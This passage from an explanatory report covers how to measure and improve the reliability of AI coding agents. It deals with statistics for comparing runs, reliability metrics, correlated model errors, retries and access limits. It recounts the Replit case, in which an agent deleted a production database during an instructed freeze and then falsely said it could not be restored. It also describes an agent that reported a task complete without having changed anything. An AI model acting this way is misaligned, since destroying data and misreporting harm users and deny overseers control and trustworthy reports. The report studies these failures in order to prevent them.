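The 80% is called the test's power. If σ is 1.5 points, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting a 10-point gain takes only one run of each, provided the team already knows σ.

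Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used almost the same formula for their flight task. They estimated that confirming the benefit of switching to a larger model would take about 21 runs with each model. Telling the best and worst agents apart would take 39 runs of each agent on one of those models and 113 on the other.

A small task set needs more runs because each task has more influence on the score. If *p* is the chance of success on a task and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all *N* tasks, then σ² = *W*/*N*. For the spreadsheet team's 50 faults, *W* is about 0.07, so σ is about 3.7 points. Detecting a 2-point gain would take 55 runs of each version, or 2,750 trials per version. With four runs of each, the team could reliably detect only gains of at least 7 or 8 points.

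Jarmak advises setting δ before the test to the smallest gain that would change the decision. If a new model costs twice as much and the team would switch only for a 10-point gain, it doesn't need a test that can detect a 2-point gain. The estimate of σ should come from a pilot with the team's own agent and tasks, with some margin added because a small pilot can underestimate it.

### Will the result hold for new tasks?

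The formula above covers only run-to-run noise on a fixed set of tasks. A different 50 faults might have been easier or harder, and repeating the same ones does not reduce that uncertainty. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources:

variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

*B* is the variance in success rates between tasks, and *R* is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. For the spreadsheet team's patches, *B* is about 0.14. The table shows the approximate 95% interval around the 70% pass rate for different designs.

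| Design | Trials | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 faults, 1 run | 50 | ±13 points |
| 50 faults, 4 runs | 200 | ±11 points |
| 50 faults, unlimited runs | – | ±10 points |
| 200 faults, 1 run | 200 | ±6 points |

With the same 200 trials, running more faults is much more informative than repeating the same ones, but old faults with usable tests take time to prepare. Zhou and colleagues show that the most efficient number of runs per fault is √(*W*/*B* × time to prepare a fault / time to run a trial). For the team, *W*/*B* is 0.5, so if preparing a fault takes as long as 32 trials, four runs per fault is most efficient.

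Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. About 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. These figures are for short problems at a low temperature. Half of the test cases used by Podivilov and colleagues were unstable, and for those test cases as a whole the same formula gives a limit of about 40%.

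A common mistake is to treat 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent trials. In this study, this made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting results on new problems. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the same interval was about twice as wide as it should have been, because the calculation treats consistent differences in difficulty between problems as random noise. With correct intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

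### Comparing systems task by task

When two versions attempt the same faults, the team can compare their results on each fault. This removes much of the uncertainty about difficulty, because a hard fault tends to lower both scores. If *x* and *y* are the versions' scores on each task, the variance of the average difference is

(variance of *x* + variance of *y* − 2 × covariance of *x* and *y*) / *N*.

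The covariance is positive when both versions do well on the same tasks, so subtracting it narrows the interval. Suppose the team tries an old and a new version once on each of its 50 faults:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version succeeds** | 31 | 1 |
| **Old version fails** | 9 | 9 |

The new version fixes 40 faults and the old one fixes 32. If these results came from two unrelated sets of 50 faults, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for paired passes and failures, uses only the ten faults that one version fixes and the other doesn't. The new version fixes nine of these and the old version fixes one. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to fix any one of the ten, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction,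 would occur only 2% of the time. The paired comparison therefore gives stronger evidence from the same trials.

The comparison is valid only if both versions get the same code, tools, time limits and graders. Jarmak rejected one of her own designs because one system received a modified copy of the repository and the other received the original.

Pairing does not remove run-to-run noise, and an overloaded server could spoil many trials in the same run. Jarmak considers three repeats a workable minimum. In one of her tests, one configuration scored 0.054 higher than another after a single run, largely because it scored 0.300 higher on one of the five tasks. After three repeats of each, the overall lead was 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074, and the lead on that task had disappeared. She averaged the repeats for each task first, so the analysis had five pairs of scores rather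 than 15.

### Setting a release threshold

A conventional test suite usually has to pass in full before a release. If a suite has 50 independent checks that each pass 95% of the time, all 50 will pass in only 8% of runs (0.95⁵⁰). For the whole suite to pass 95% of the time, each check would have to pass 99.9% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench*, the best model earned 44% of the available credit for intermediate results but completed only 3.8% of the tasks in full.

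The team should therefore set a minimum pass rate for most checks, and require every trial to pass only when checking for unacceptable actions, such as deleting a user's files. Even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true success rate is probably above 86%, because a system with a rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of passing all 20. It takes 59 successes in a row to show that the rate is probably above 95%, and 299 to show that it is probably above 99%.

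A small test may not settle the question, so *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The classification step in the team's example record had a pass rate of 93%, with an interval from 90% to 96%. It would pass a requirement of 88% and fail one of 97%. A requirement of 95% falls within the interval, so the result would be inconclusive and the team would need more reports. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* similarly describes a release gate that can promote a version, hold it or roll it back.

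When the team replaces a working version, it also needs to know that the new one is not much worse. Finding no statistically significant drop is weak evidence of this, because with four runs of each version on the 50 faults, the team would miss a real 5-point drop about half the time. A better rule is to release the new version only if the interval for the difference excludes a drop of more than 5 points. The interval extends about 5 points on either side of the measured difference, so a new version that scored 1 point higher would pass (−4 to +6), while one that scored 1 point lower would need more runs (−6 to +4).

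Jarmak recommends recording the rule before the first trial, because otherwise a team may excuse a drop in a version it likes and reject the same drop in another. If the team changes the new version after a failure, it has to start the trials again.

### Handling unstable tests

When checks give mixed results, the team can record how often each one normally passes and look for a change in that rate. Deleting these checks would leave the team without tests for many of the faults on which the agent could improve or get worse, and rerunning them until they pass would hide a real decline.

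Suppose a check that normally passes 95% of the time passes only three times out of five. A result at least that bad would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But with 50 such checks, at least one would score that low by chance in about two releases out of three. The team should respond by running a new batch of trials on that check, of a size fixed in advance, and base its decision on the new batch alone. If it added the new trials to the old ones, the unlucky result that prompted the investigation would still count against the new version.

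### Stopping early

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. At $5 to $15 a trial, a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per run. A hundred trials is about right if the team already knows that the old success rate was 90%. If the team has to measure the old version too, it needs more than 200 trials of each version per scenario.

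The team could save money by stopping as soon as the result was clear, but it can't simply apply an ordinary test after every batch. Each look is another chance for a false alarm, and five looks at the 5% level raise the total risk to about 14%. A sequential test allows for this. The one Bhardwaj uses, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible success rates after every trial, for instance 90% (acceptable) and 80% (too low):

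1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After a success, the team multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. After a failure, it multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.
3. If the ratio reaches 18, the version fails. If it falls to about 0.105, the version passes. These limits correspond to the same 5% and 10% error rates.
4. Otherwise, the team runs another trial.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Each failure cancels out about six successes. This method reduced the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments with five models, but the reduction is smaller when the true rate lies between the two values. The team should run its faults in random order, because a series of easy ones at the start could end the test too soon.

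### Cheaper comparisons

Another way to save money is to repeat only some of the runs. For *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), repeating every combination three times would have cost about $7,500. The researchers instead ran all eight baseline settings three times to measure the noise, repeated nine of the 24 settings being compared with the baselines, and ran the other 15 once. Small differences between single runs therefore remain unresolved. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build web applications, ran closed models three times and open models once, and cautions that score gaps of about 0.01 do not establish a ranking.

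Teams can also get more information from each trial by comparing records of what the agent did, such as its pattern of tool calls. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour does not necessarily make an agent's patches worse, so the team would still have to check their quality.

*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) combines partial credit with a small, fixed set of tasks. The method starts from published results in which 50 combinations of model and effort setting attempted each of the DeepSWE benchmark's 113 tasks four times. It picks one of the four attempts at random for each combination and measures how closely the scores on each task follow the combinations' scores on the whole benchmark. After repeating this 10,000 times, it ranks the tasks by how consistently their scores follow the overall scores,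 then goes down the list and selects those that fit the budget. It scores an attempt by the share of new tests that pass, so a nearly complete fix scores higher than a useless one.

In a projection from the published data, nine tasks with one run each were enough to distinguish two models whose full scores differed by 20.3 points. Running the nine tasks on both models cost $113, compared with $3,064 for the full set of trials. Much of the saving came from dropping repeat runs and using partial credit, since one run of nearly all the tasks would have cost $741. Most changes to a prompt or tool affect scores by much less than 20 points.

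Conn also used eight of the tasks to revise a coding agent's instructions. The score rose from 36.5% with the first version to 42.4% with the one he adopted, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.33). The cost fell by 58%, and fell on all eight tasks, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Eight tasks were therefore enough to confirm a large saving but not a 6-point gain in quality.

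The published scores did not hold in Conn's harness. For one model at low effort, the method predicted a score of about −0.5% (the scale can go below zero), but the model scored 20.4%. It scored 14.8% when the same test was repeated with no changes. A team that uses such a small set should therefore run its current version several times in its own harness before it tests a change.

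## Do more capable models behave more reliably?

If the spreadsheet team switches to a stronger model, it can expect the agent to fix more faults, but it is less clear that the agent will give the same result each time, cope with unusual wording, or give any warning before it fails. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured these properties separately from the success rate and concluded that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Some later studies, including tests of newer models, found a closer link between capability and reliability.

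### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton framework takes its four dimensions from engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robustness is whether it still works when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates how likely it is to succeed. Safety here means only whether the agent keeps to its rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

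| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
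| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool failures / normal success rate, up to 1 |
| | Environment | Success rate with renamed fields and changed formats / normal success rate, up to 1 |
| | Wording | Success rate with reworded instructions / normal success rate, up to 1 |
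| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate, with runs grouped by confidence |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rules |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity where the agent broke a rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

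A task that succeeds in four runs out of five has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five has 0.04. A task that fails every time scores 1, because the metric measures only whether results repeat. In the spreadsheet team's patch test, 36 faults had the same result in all four trials and 14 had mixed results, which score 0.25 each, so the agent's outcome consistency is 0.79. An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a zero, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

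Runs that are similar by one measure can differ by another, so one consistency metric is not enough. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that variation in a coding agent's number of steps between runs barely predicted variation in its commands or patches.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The score is not a probability, so 0.87 does not mean an agent works 87% of the time.

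### What 24 months of progress changed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and pays refunds for simulated customers. They left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

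Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with tool failures, with changed data formats, and with five rewordings of each instruction that imitated hurried users, including their typos and abbreviations. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Success rates rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents often failed to repeat their successes. They chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model can find more ways to attempt a task. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where their most common violation was a wrong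 charge or refund.

Capability and reliability appear more closely linked on Princeton University's leaderboard than in this summary. The six agents with the highest success rates (66.5% to 80%) also have the six highest overall reliability scores (0.84 to 0.87). The other nine have reliability scores between 0.69 and 0.80. Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy, but the two scores use different scales, and several parts of the reliability score were already close to their maximum.

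Outcome consistency can also hide progress. On the leaderboard, an agent that succeeds 17% of the time scores 0.80, one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.55, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.85. The weakest agent is consistent mainly because it usually fails. Replacing it with the strongest would raise the success rate from 17% to 80%, but would raise outcome consistency by only 0.05.

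The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two benchmarks, each with one harness. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether agents had broken rules. Its use of temperature 0 may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use, although Bjarnason and colleagues found no such effect on coding tasks. The newest Anthropic model it tested is Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover today's leading models.

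### Knowing when a patch is likely to be wrong

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the patches it gives 80% confidence are good. It discriminates well if it gives good patches higher confidence than bad ones. An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose agent C fixes 90 of 100 faults and states 90% confidence every time. Agent D fixes only 70. It states 98% confidence in 50 patches, 49 of which are good, and 42% in the other 50, 21 of which are good. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but C's discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, while D's is 0.83 (counting ties as half).

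If a developer has time to review only half of the patches, those from C have to be chosen at random, and about five bad ones will go out unreviewed. With D, the developer can review the 50 doubtful patches, and only one bad patch will go out. D is therefore safer despite its lower success rate, though it leaves the developer with far more failed patches to deal with.

The Brier score reverses this ranking, with 0.91 for C and 0.87 for D, because it also rewards a high success rate. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall predictability from the Brier score alone, so an agent's overall reliability score can rise with its success rate even if its confidence doesn't help predict when it will fail.

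Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and has worsened in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, for most models, picking the answers with the highest confidence was no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

Agents can be underconfident as well as overconfident. They were severely overconfident on τ-bench, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, found the opposite on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research. Five OpenAI models succeeded in 93% of runs, yet their average stated confidence was 32.1%. Confidence fell when commands produced errors, but those errors did not predict whether the task would fail. No agent's confidence separated successes from failures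 better than chance, although this is hard to measure with so few failures. A person assigned to check every result below 80% confidence would have spent most of their time on correct work.

The spreadsheet team should therefore test an agent's stated confidence on its own faults before using it to decide which patches need review.

### Reworded instructions and broken tools

On Princeton University's leaderboard, agents keep 76% to 96% of their success rate when the instructions are reworded. The losses are larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. A customer-service agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a very different web search. Some rewordings may also have lost a detail of the task, since the automatic checks removed only formatting debris and very short texts. The spreadsheet team can run this test by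 rewriting a sample of old reports, having a developer confirm that each rewrite describes the same fault, and then comparing the records.

Most agents scored close to 1 for handling tool failures, but the test was mild. The researchers' software introduced a fault in 20% of calls and, according to the published pseudocode, retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten would persist through all three retries, so the agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of its calls.

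Harsher tests had larger effects. *Claw-Eval* (2026) injected errors or delays into up to 60% of calls. Agents were still about as likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but much less likely to succeed in all three. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, the gap between those two rates grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that had hazards in the environment. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. This drop was nearly twice as many points as that of the five weakest models, though the strongest also started with higher scores. Most of the loss came from tasks that a model could no longer solve in any of four attempts. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so a team that looked only at clean scores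 could have overlooked it.

### The case for waiting for better models

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and one that nearly always succeeds must be highly consistent. If the average success rate is *a*, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², because the average of squared numbers is never less than the square of their average. This minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%. A team could conclude that better models will bring consistency without separate work on it.

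Several studies support this view. In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), 19 models attempted tasks that required calling web services in the right order. The best and worst models differed by only 7 percentage points in the share of tasks they solved at least once in five runs, but by 44 points in the share they solved in all five. If most models can solve nearly the same tasks, their average success rates differ mainly because some repeat their successes more often, so raising the average is almost the same as raising consistency.

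Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute compared three generations of Claude and GPT models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). With large token budgets, the newer models usually solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably. However, the agents could submit many answers per run, and in some tests they were told whether each answer was correct. The patch-writing agent would not get that feedback. Nadgir and colleagues also found that the more accurate of their five agents were more consistent. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's results on pass-or-fail tasks hardly varied over ten attempts, while those of two weaker models varied widely.

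Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds fully only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same success rate can still differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time.

A model can score higher on average and still be less consistent. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned it in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model on individual tasks, yet its overall score varied least between runs because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

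Opus is still slightly more likely to succeed in a single attempt at an unfamiliar task. Astra's consistency is more useful if a team can learn from past trials which kinds of fault Astra always fixes, and give it only those.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for average success (58.3%) but second for the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs (46.9%). Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), between 18% and 46% of professional tasks, depending on the model, changed category (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

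Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that suggests names for a new product should not return the same list every time, and an agent that tries different methods may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise teams to leave out metrics that conflict with their purpose. The spreadsheet team needs consistent records, but it has little reason to care whether the agent reads files in the same order each time.

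The case for relying on capability is strong when a job's difficulty stays the same. Bug reports won't become harder to classify as models improve, so if the success rate rises from 90% to 99%, the results must become more repeatable. But a team that trusts its agent to write patches will probably start giving it harder faults, and the agent may fix only 60% of them.

A higher success rate also does not guarantee that the remaining errors are harmless or that the agent will flag them.

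## How can a pipeline contain the failures of its steps?

A pipeline with 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time completes all of them only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The bug pipeline has few main stages, but in one of them the patch-writing agent makes many decisions, such as which file to open and what to change. If software can detect a failed step, it can retry that step, which sharply improves the odds of completing the pipeline.

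| Design | One step succeeds | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% |
| One retry, with a check that catches 80% of failures | 98.8% | 79% |
| One retry, with a perfect check | 99.75% | 95% |

With a perfect check, a step fails only if both attempts fail (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%). With the weaker check, 95% of steps succeed on the first attempt, and another 3.8% fail, are caught and succeed on the retry (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). The table assumes that the check never rejects good work and that attempts are independent, so a step that has just failed still has a 95% chance of succeeding on the retry.

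A retry is usually not independent of the first attempt, because a step that has failed once is more likely to be a hard one. If only half of retries succeeded, the perfect check would get the pipeline to 60%, not 95%. In the spreadsheet team's patch test, the agent fixed 70% of faults on a single attempt. An independent second attempt would have raised this to 91%, but the measured pass@2 was 77%.

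### When models fail together

Two copies of a model tend to share weaknesses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. Some of these joint failures may have been errors that the first agent passed on. But the agents' failures were less closely linked when the second agent used a different model, so sharing a model must explain part of the link. Using a different model from another company did not weaken the link further.

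Teams often have one agent review another's work. If both use the same model, the reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the work is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

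Shared errors limit what a team can gain from majority voting. If three independent classifiers are each right 90% of the time, at least two of them will be right 97% of the time. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. The vote missed some of these answers because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

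In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models read official hazard statements from saved web pages about nine chemicals, with ten runs per model for each chemical. On the seven chemicals with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected against the weakest model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model, and nine chemicals are too few to tell which of those two is more reliable. The software that combines the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if it failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash.

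A vote among models makes sense when a team doesn't know which one is best. Otherwise, it is usually better to use the best model and check its work against a different kind of evidence, such as the results of running the program. Disagreement between models can still be a reason to ask a person, though agreement doesn't prove the models right.

### Checks, retries and fallbacks

The simplest way to reduce model errors is to make fewer model calls. If conventional code can handle 12 of the 20 steps with almost no errors, all eight remaining steps will succeed in 66% of runs, even without retries. In the bug pipeline, conventional code can look up who maintains a component, run the tests and open the pull request. The model is needed only to interpret the report and write the patch.

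Checks between steps stop errors from spreading. A validator can reject a malformed record. Before a long test run starts, conventional code can confirm that a patch applies cleanly and that the program still builds. It can also flag a patch that changes files outside the component named in the record, since either the record or the patch may be wrong.

Checks can fail for reasons unrelated to the work. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran 3.2% of automated builds on unchanged code. About two thirds of those builds gave different results across runs. Developers chose which builds to rerun, so the rate for all builds is probably much lower. Jarmak recommends recording a check as "indeterminate" if it timed out or examined the wrong version, and then repeating the check rather than the work. A pass should count only for the exact version tested,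 even if the next edit is small.

Retries work well for temporary problems such as a busy server, but quickly stop helping with hard tasks. Suppose the spreadsheet team has a check that recognises every bad patch. For every 100 faults, the agent would retry 30 and fix about seven more. A third attempt at the remaining 23 would fix an average of only 0.5 more. A retry is more likely to work if something changes, for instance if the agent receives the failed test's output or a different model takes over.

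With an imperfect check, more retries also give bad patches more chances to pass. If the agent can't fix a particular fault and the check catches 80% of its bad patches, there is a 20% chance of accepting a bad patch after one attempt. With up to five attempts, the chance rises to 67%, assuming the check is equally likely to miss each bad patch.

Retries at several levels multiply. If the agent harness, the software library it uses and the pipeline each allow three attempts, one failing call can become 27 requests. Jarmak warns that unrestricted retries add load to a service just when it has the least capacity. The pipeline needs one overall limit on attempts, with pauses of varying length between them.

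After reaching the limit, the pipeline can use a fallback, such as a backup model that the team has already tested, or pass the report to a developer. The developer should receive the original report, the attempted patches and the results of the failed checks. Good reasons to escalate include repeated failures, conflicting attempts and changes to code that handles users' files. Low stated confidence is another good reason if the team's own tests support using it.

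Long pipelines also need checkpoints, which are saved results from which work can resume after a crash. A checkpoint should contain the patch and test results, not just a list of steps marked as done. Jarmak describes a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed with a nearly complete task list, although the earlier attempt had changed nothing. The agent ticked off the remaining items, again without changing anything, and reported the task complete.

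### Repeating a step without repeating its effects

Suppose the pipeline opens a pull request for the export fix and crashes before it records this:

1. The pipeline asks the code-hosting service to open a pull request.
2. The service opens it.
3. The pipeline crashes before saving the result.
4. After restarting, the pipeline finds no record of a pull request and asks for another one.

Developers now have two pull requests for one fault. Recording the action first doesn't solve the problem, because a crash before the request is sent would leave a record of a pull request that doesn't exist. Jarmak points out that a better model can't remove this gap between an action and its record.

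The usual solution is an operation identifier. Before it acts, the pipeline records the planned action under an identifier such as "report-4812-open-pull-request" and sends that identifier with the request. If the service receives the same identifier again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. Engineers call such an operation idempotent. After a crash, the pipeline should check with the service whether the action took place, a step known as reconciliation. If it can't determine this, the pipeline should mark the result as unknown and alert a person.

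Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these measures on a simulated system for alerts, support tickets and case records. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simpler designs each repeated 117 actions, while the full design repeated none. When Xu switched off reconciliation but kept the identifiers, the system still repeated no actions. However, in all 100 trials with a crash just after an action, it could no longer determine whether the action had happened. The trials show how the mechanisms work, but they reused only 24 constructed cases on a single computer and can't be used to estimate how often real systems fail.

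Some actions are safe to repeat because they take effect only from a particular starting status. When Xu dropped or delayed the responses, the simpler designs repeated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 status changes that required a particular previous status. The bug pipeline can do the same by having the tracker change a report to "fixed" only if it is "open".

The pipeline, not the model, should create the identifiers. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents whose code had failed after making some changes in a simulated set of apps. It estimates that 24.6% of the recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample repeated an earlier action, and the others deleted users' data or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the models were older or small,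 so current leading models may do better.

In a pilot with 17 of these cases, Trofimov and Novikov had a model supply its own identifiers. This didn't measurably reduce harm because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote the code. Identifiers based on the content of each request would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. But they would also have matched necessary repeats in 30 cases, such as adding a product again after emptying a shopping cart.

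Content-based identifiers can also fail in the bug pipeline when the agent runs again after a crash. The agent will probably write a slightly different patch, so an identifier calculated from the patch would not match the original. The pipeline should save the patch before opening the pull request, reuse it after a crash, and base the identifier on the report and the step.

A slow process can cause a similar problem if it is still running when the pipeline gives its job to another process. Jarmak recommends numbering each assignment and having the system that receives the changes reject any change with an old number.

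### Limiting what an agent can do

None of these measures prevents an agent from carrying out a harmful action without error. Jarmak describes an unconfirmed report from a practitioner in spring 2026 that an agent deleted a service's live database in nine seconds. The backups were reportedly lost too, because the same login details gave access to both. Any team can check whether its own systems have this weakness.

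Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its current task. The bug classifier needs no tools, so malicious instructions in a report could at worst make it return a wrong record. The patch-writing agent needs to read the code, edit an isolated copy and run tests, but it doesn't need access to users' files, the live service or the internet. A conventional program can open the pull request, and only a developer should be able to merge it.

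Jarmak recommends read-only access by default, with temporary permission for one named change to one target. Read access also needs limits, because an agent can reveal anything it can read. But if the limits are too tight, the agent works from incomplete information, as one company found with its internal agents. The team should test that forbidden actions fail and that permitted ones still work.

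A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or releasing a new version. If developers have to approve every small command, they soon start approving by reflex, so each request should cover a meaningful decision. For example, a developer could approve a plan to release a specific version to one service, but deleting data would still need separate approval.

Backups need an administrator account that the agent can't use, even indirectly by changing an access policy or asking another service to act for it. The agent can still have permission to see when the last backup ran.

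Completing a task does not show that an agent behaved safely. Jarmak cites an experiment with 6,560 trials of tasks that contained deliberate risks. In 66% of the trials, agents completed the task but also triggered a warning of unsafe behaviour.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The app was a demonstration, but the data was real, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

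At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, and SaaStr had not realised this. The agent ran destructive commands after its queries returned no data. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

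Most of the details come from Lemkin and SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking" in response to the empty queries. The model generated that explanation afterwards, so it is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

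| Control | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Separate test and production databases | The commands would have deleted only test data |
| A freeze enforced through read-only access | The database would have refused the commands |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Lemkin could have stopped the deletion, if he understood the request |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Recovery would not have depended on the agent leaving the backups intact |
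| A practised restore procedure | Lemkin would have known at once that recovery was possible |
| Retries, voting or operation identifiers | Probably nothing, since the commands worked as written |

Replit began separating development and production databases within days. It also improved its restore feature and announced a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database that opens as read-only in Replit's database tool. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

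### Testing and monitoring the whole pipeline

To investigate a failure, the team needs a trace, which is a record that connects each report to every attempt, check, operation identifier and response from another service. Jarmak suggests picking one recent piece of work and trying to reconstruct it from the existing records alone. Any question the team can't answer points to something the pipeline should record.

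Fault injection tests recovery by causing failures on purpose. The spreadsheet team can stop the pipeline just before it requests a pull request, just after the service opens one, and just after the pipeline saves the result. After each restart, there should be exactly one pull request. The team can also make the test server time out or withhold a response, to see whether the pipeline stops at its retry limit and alerts someone.

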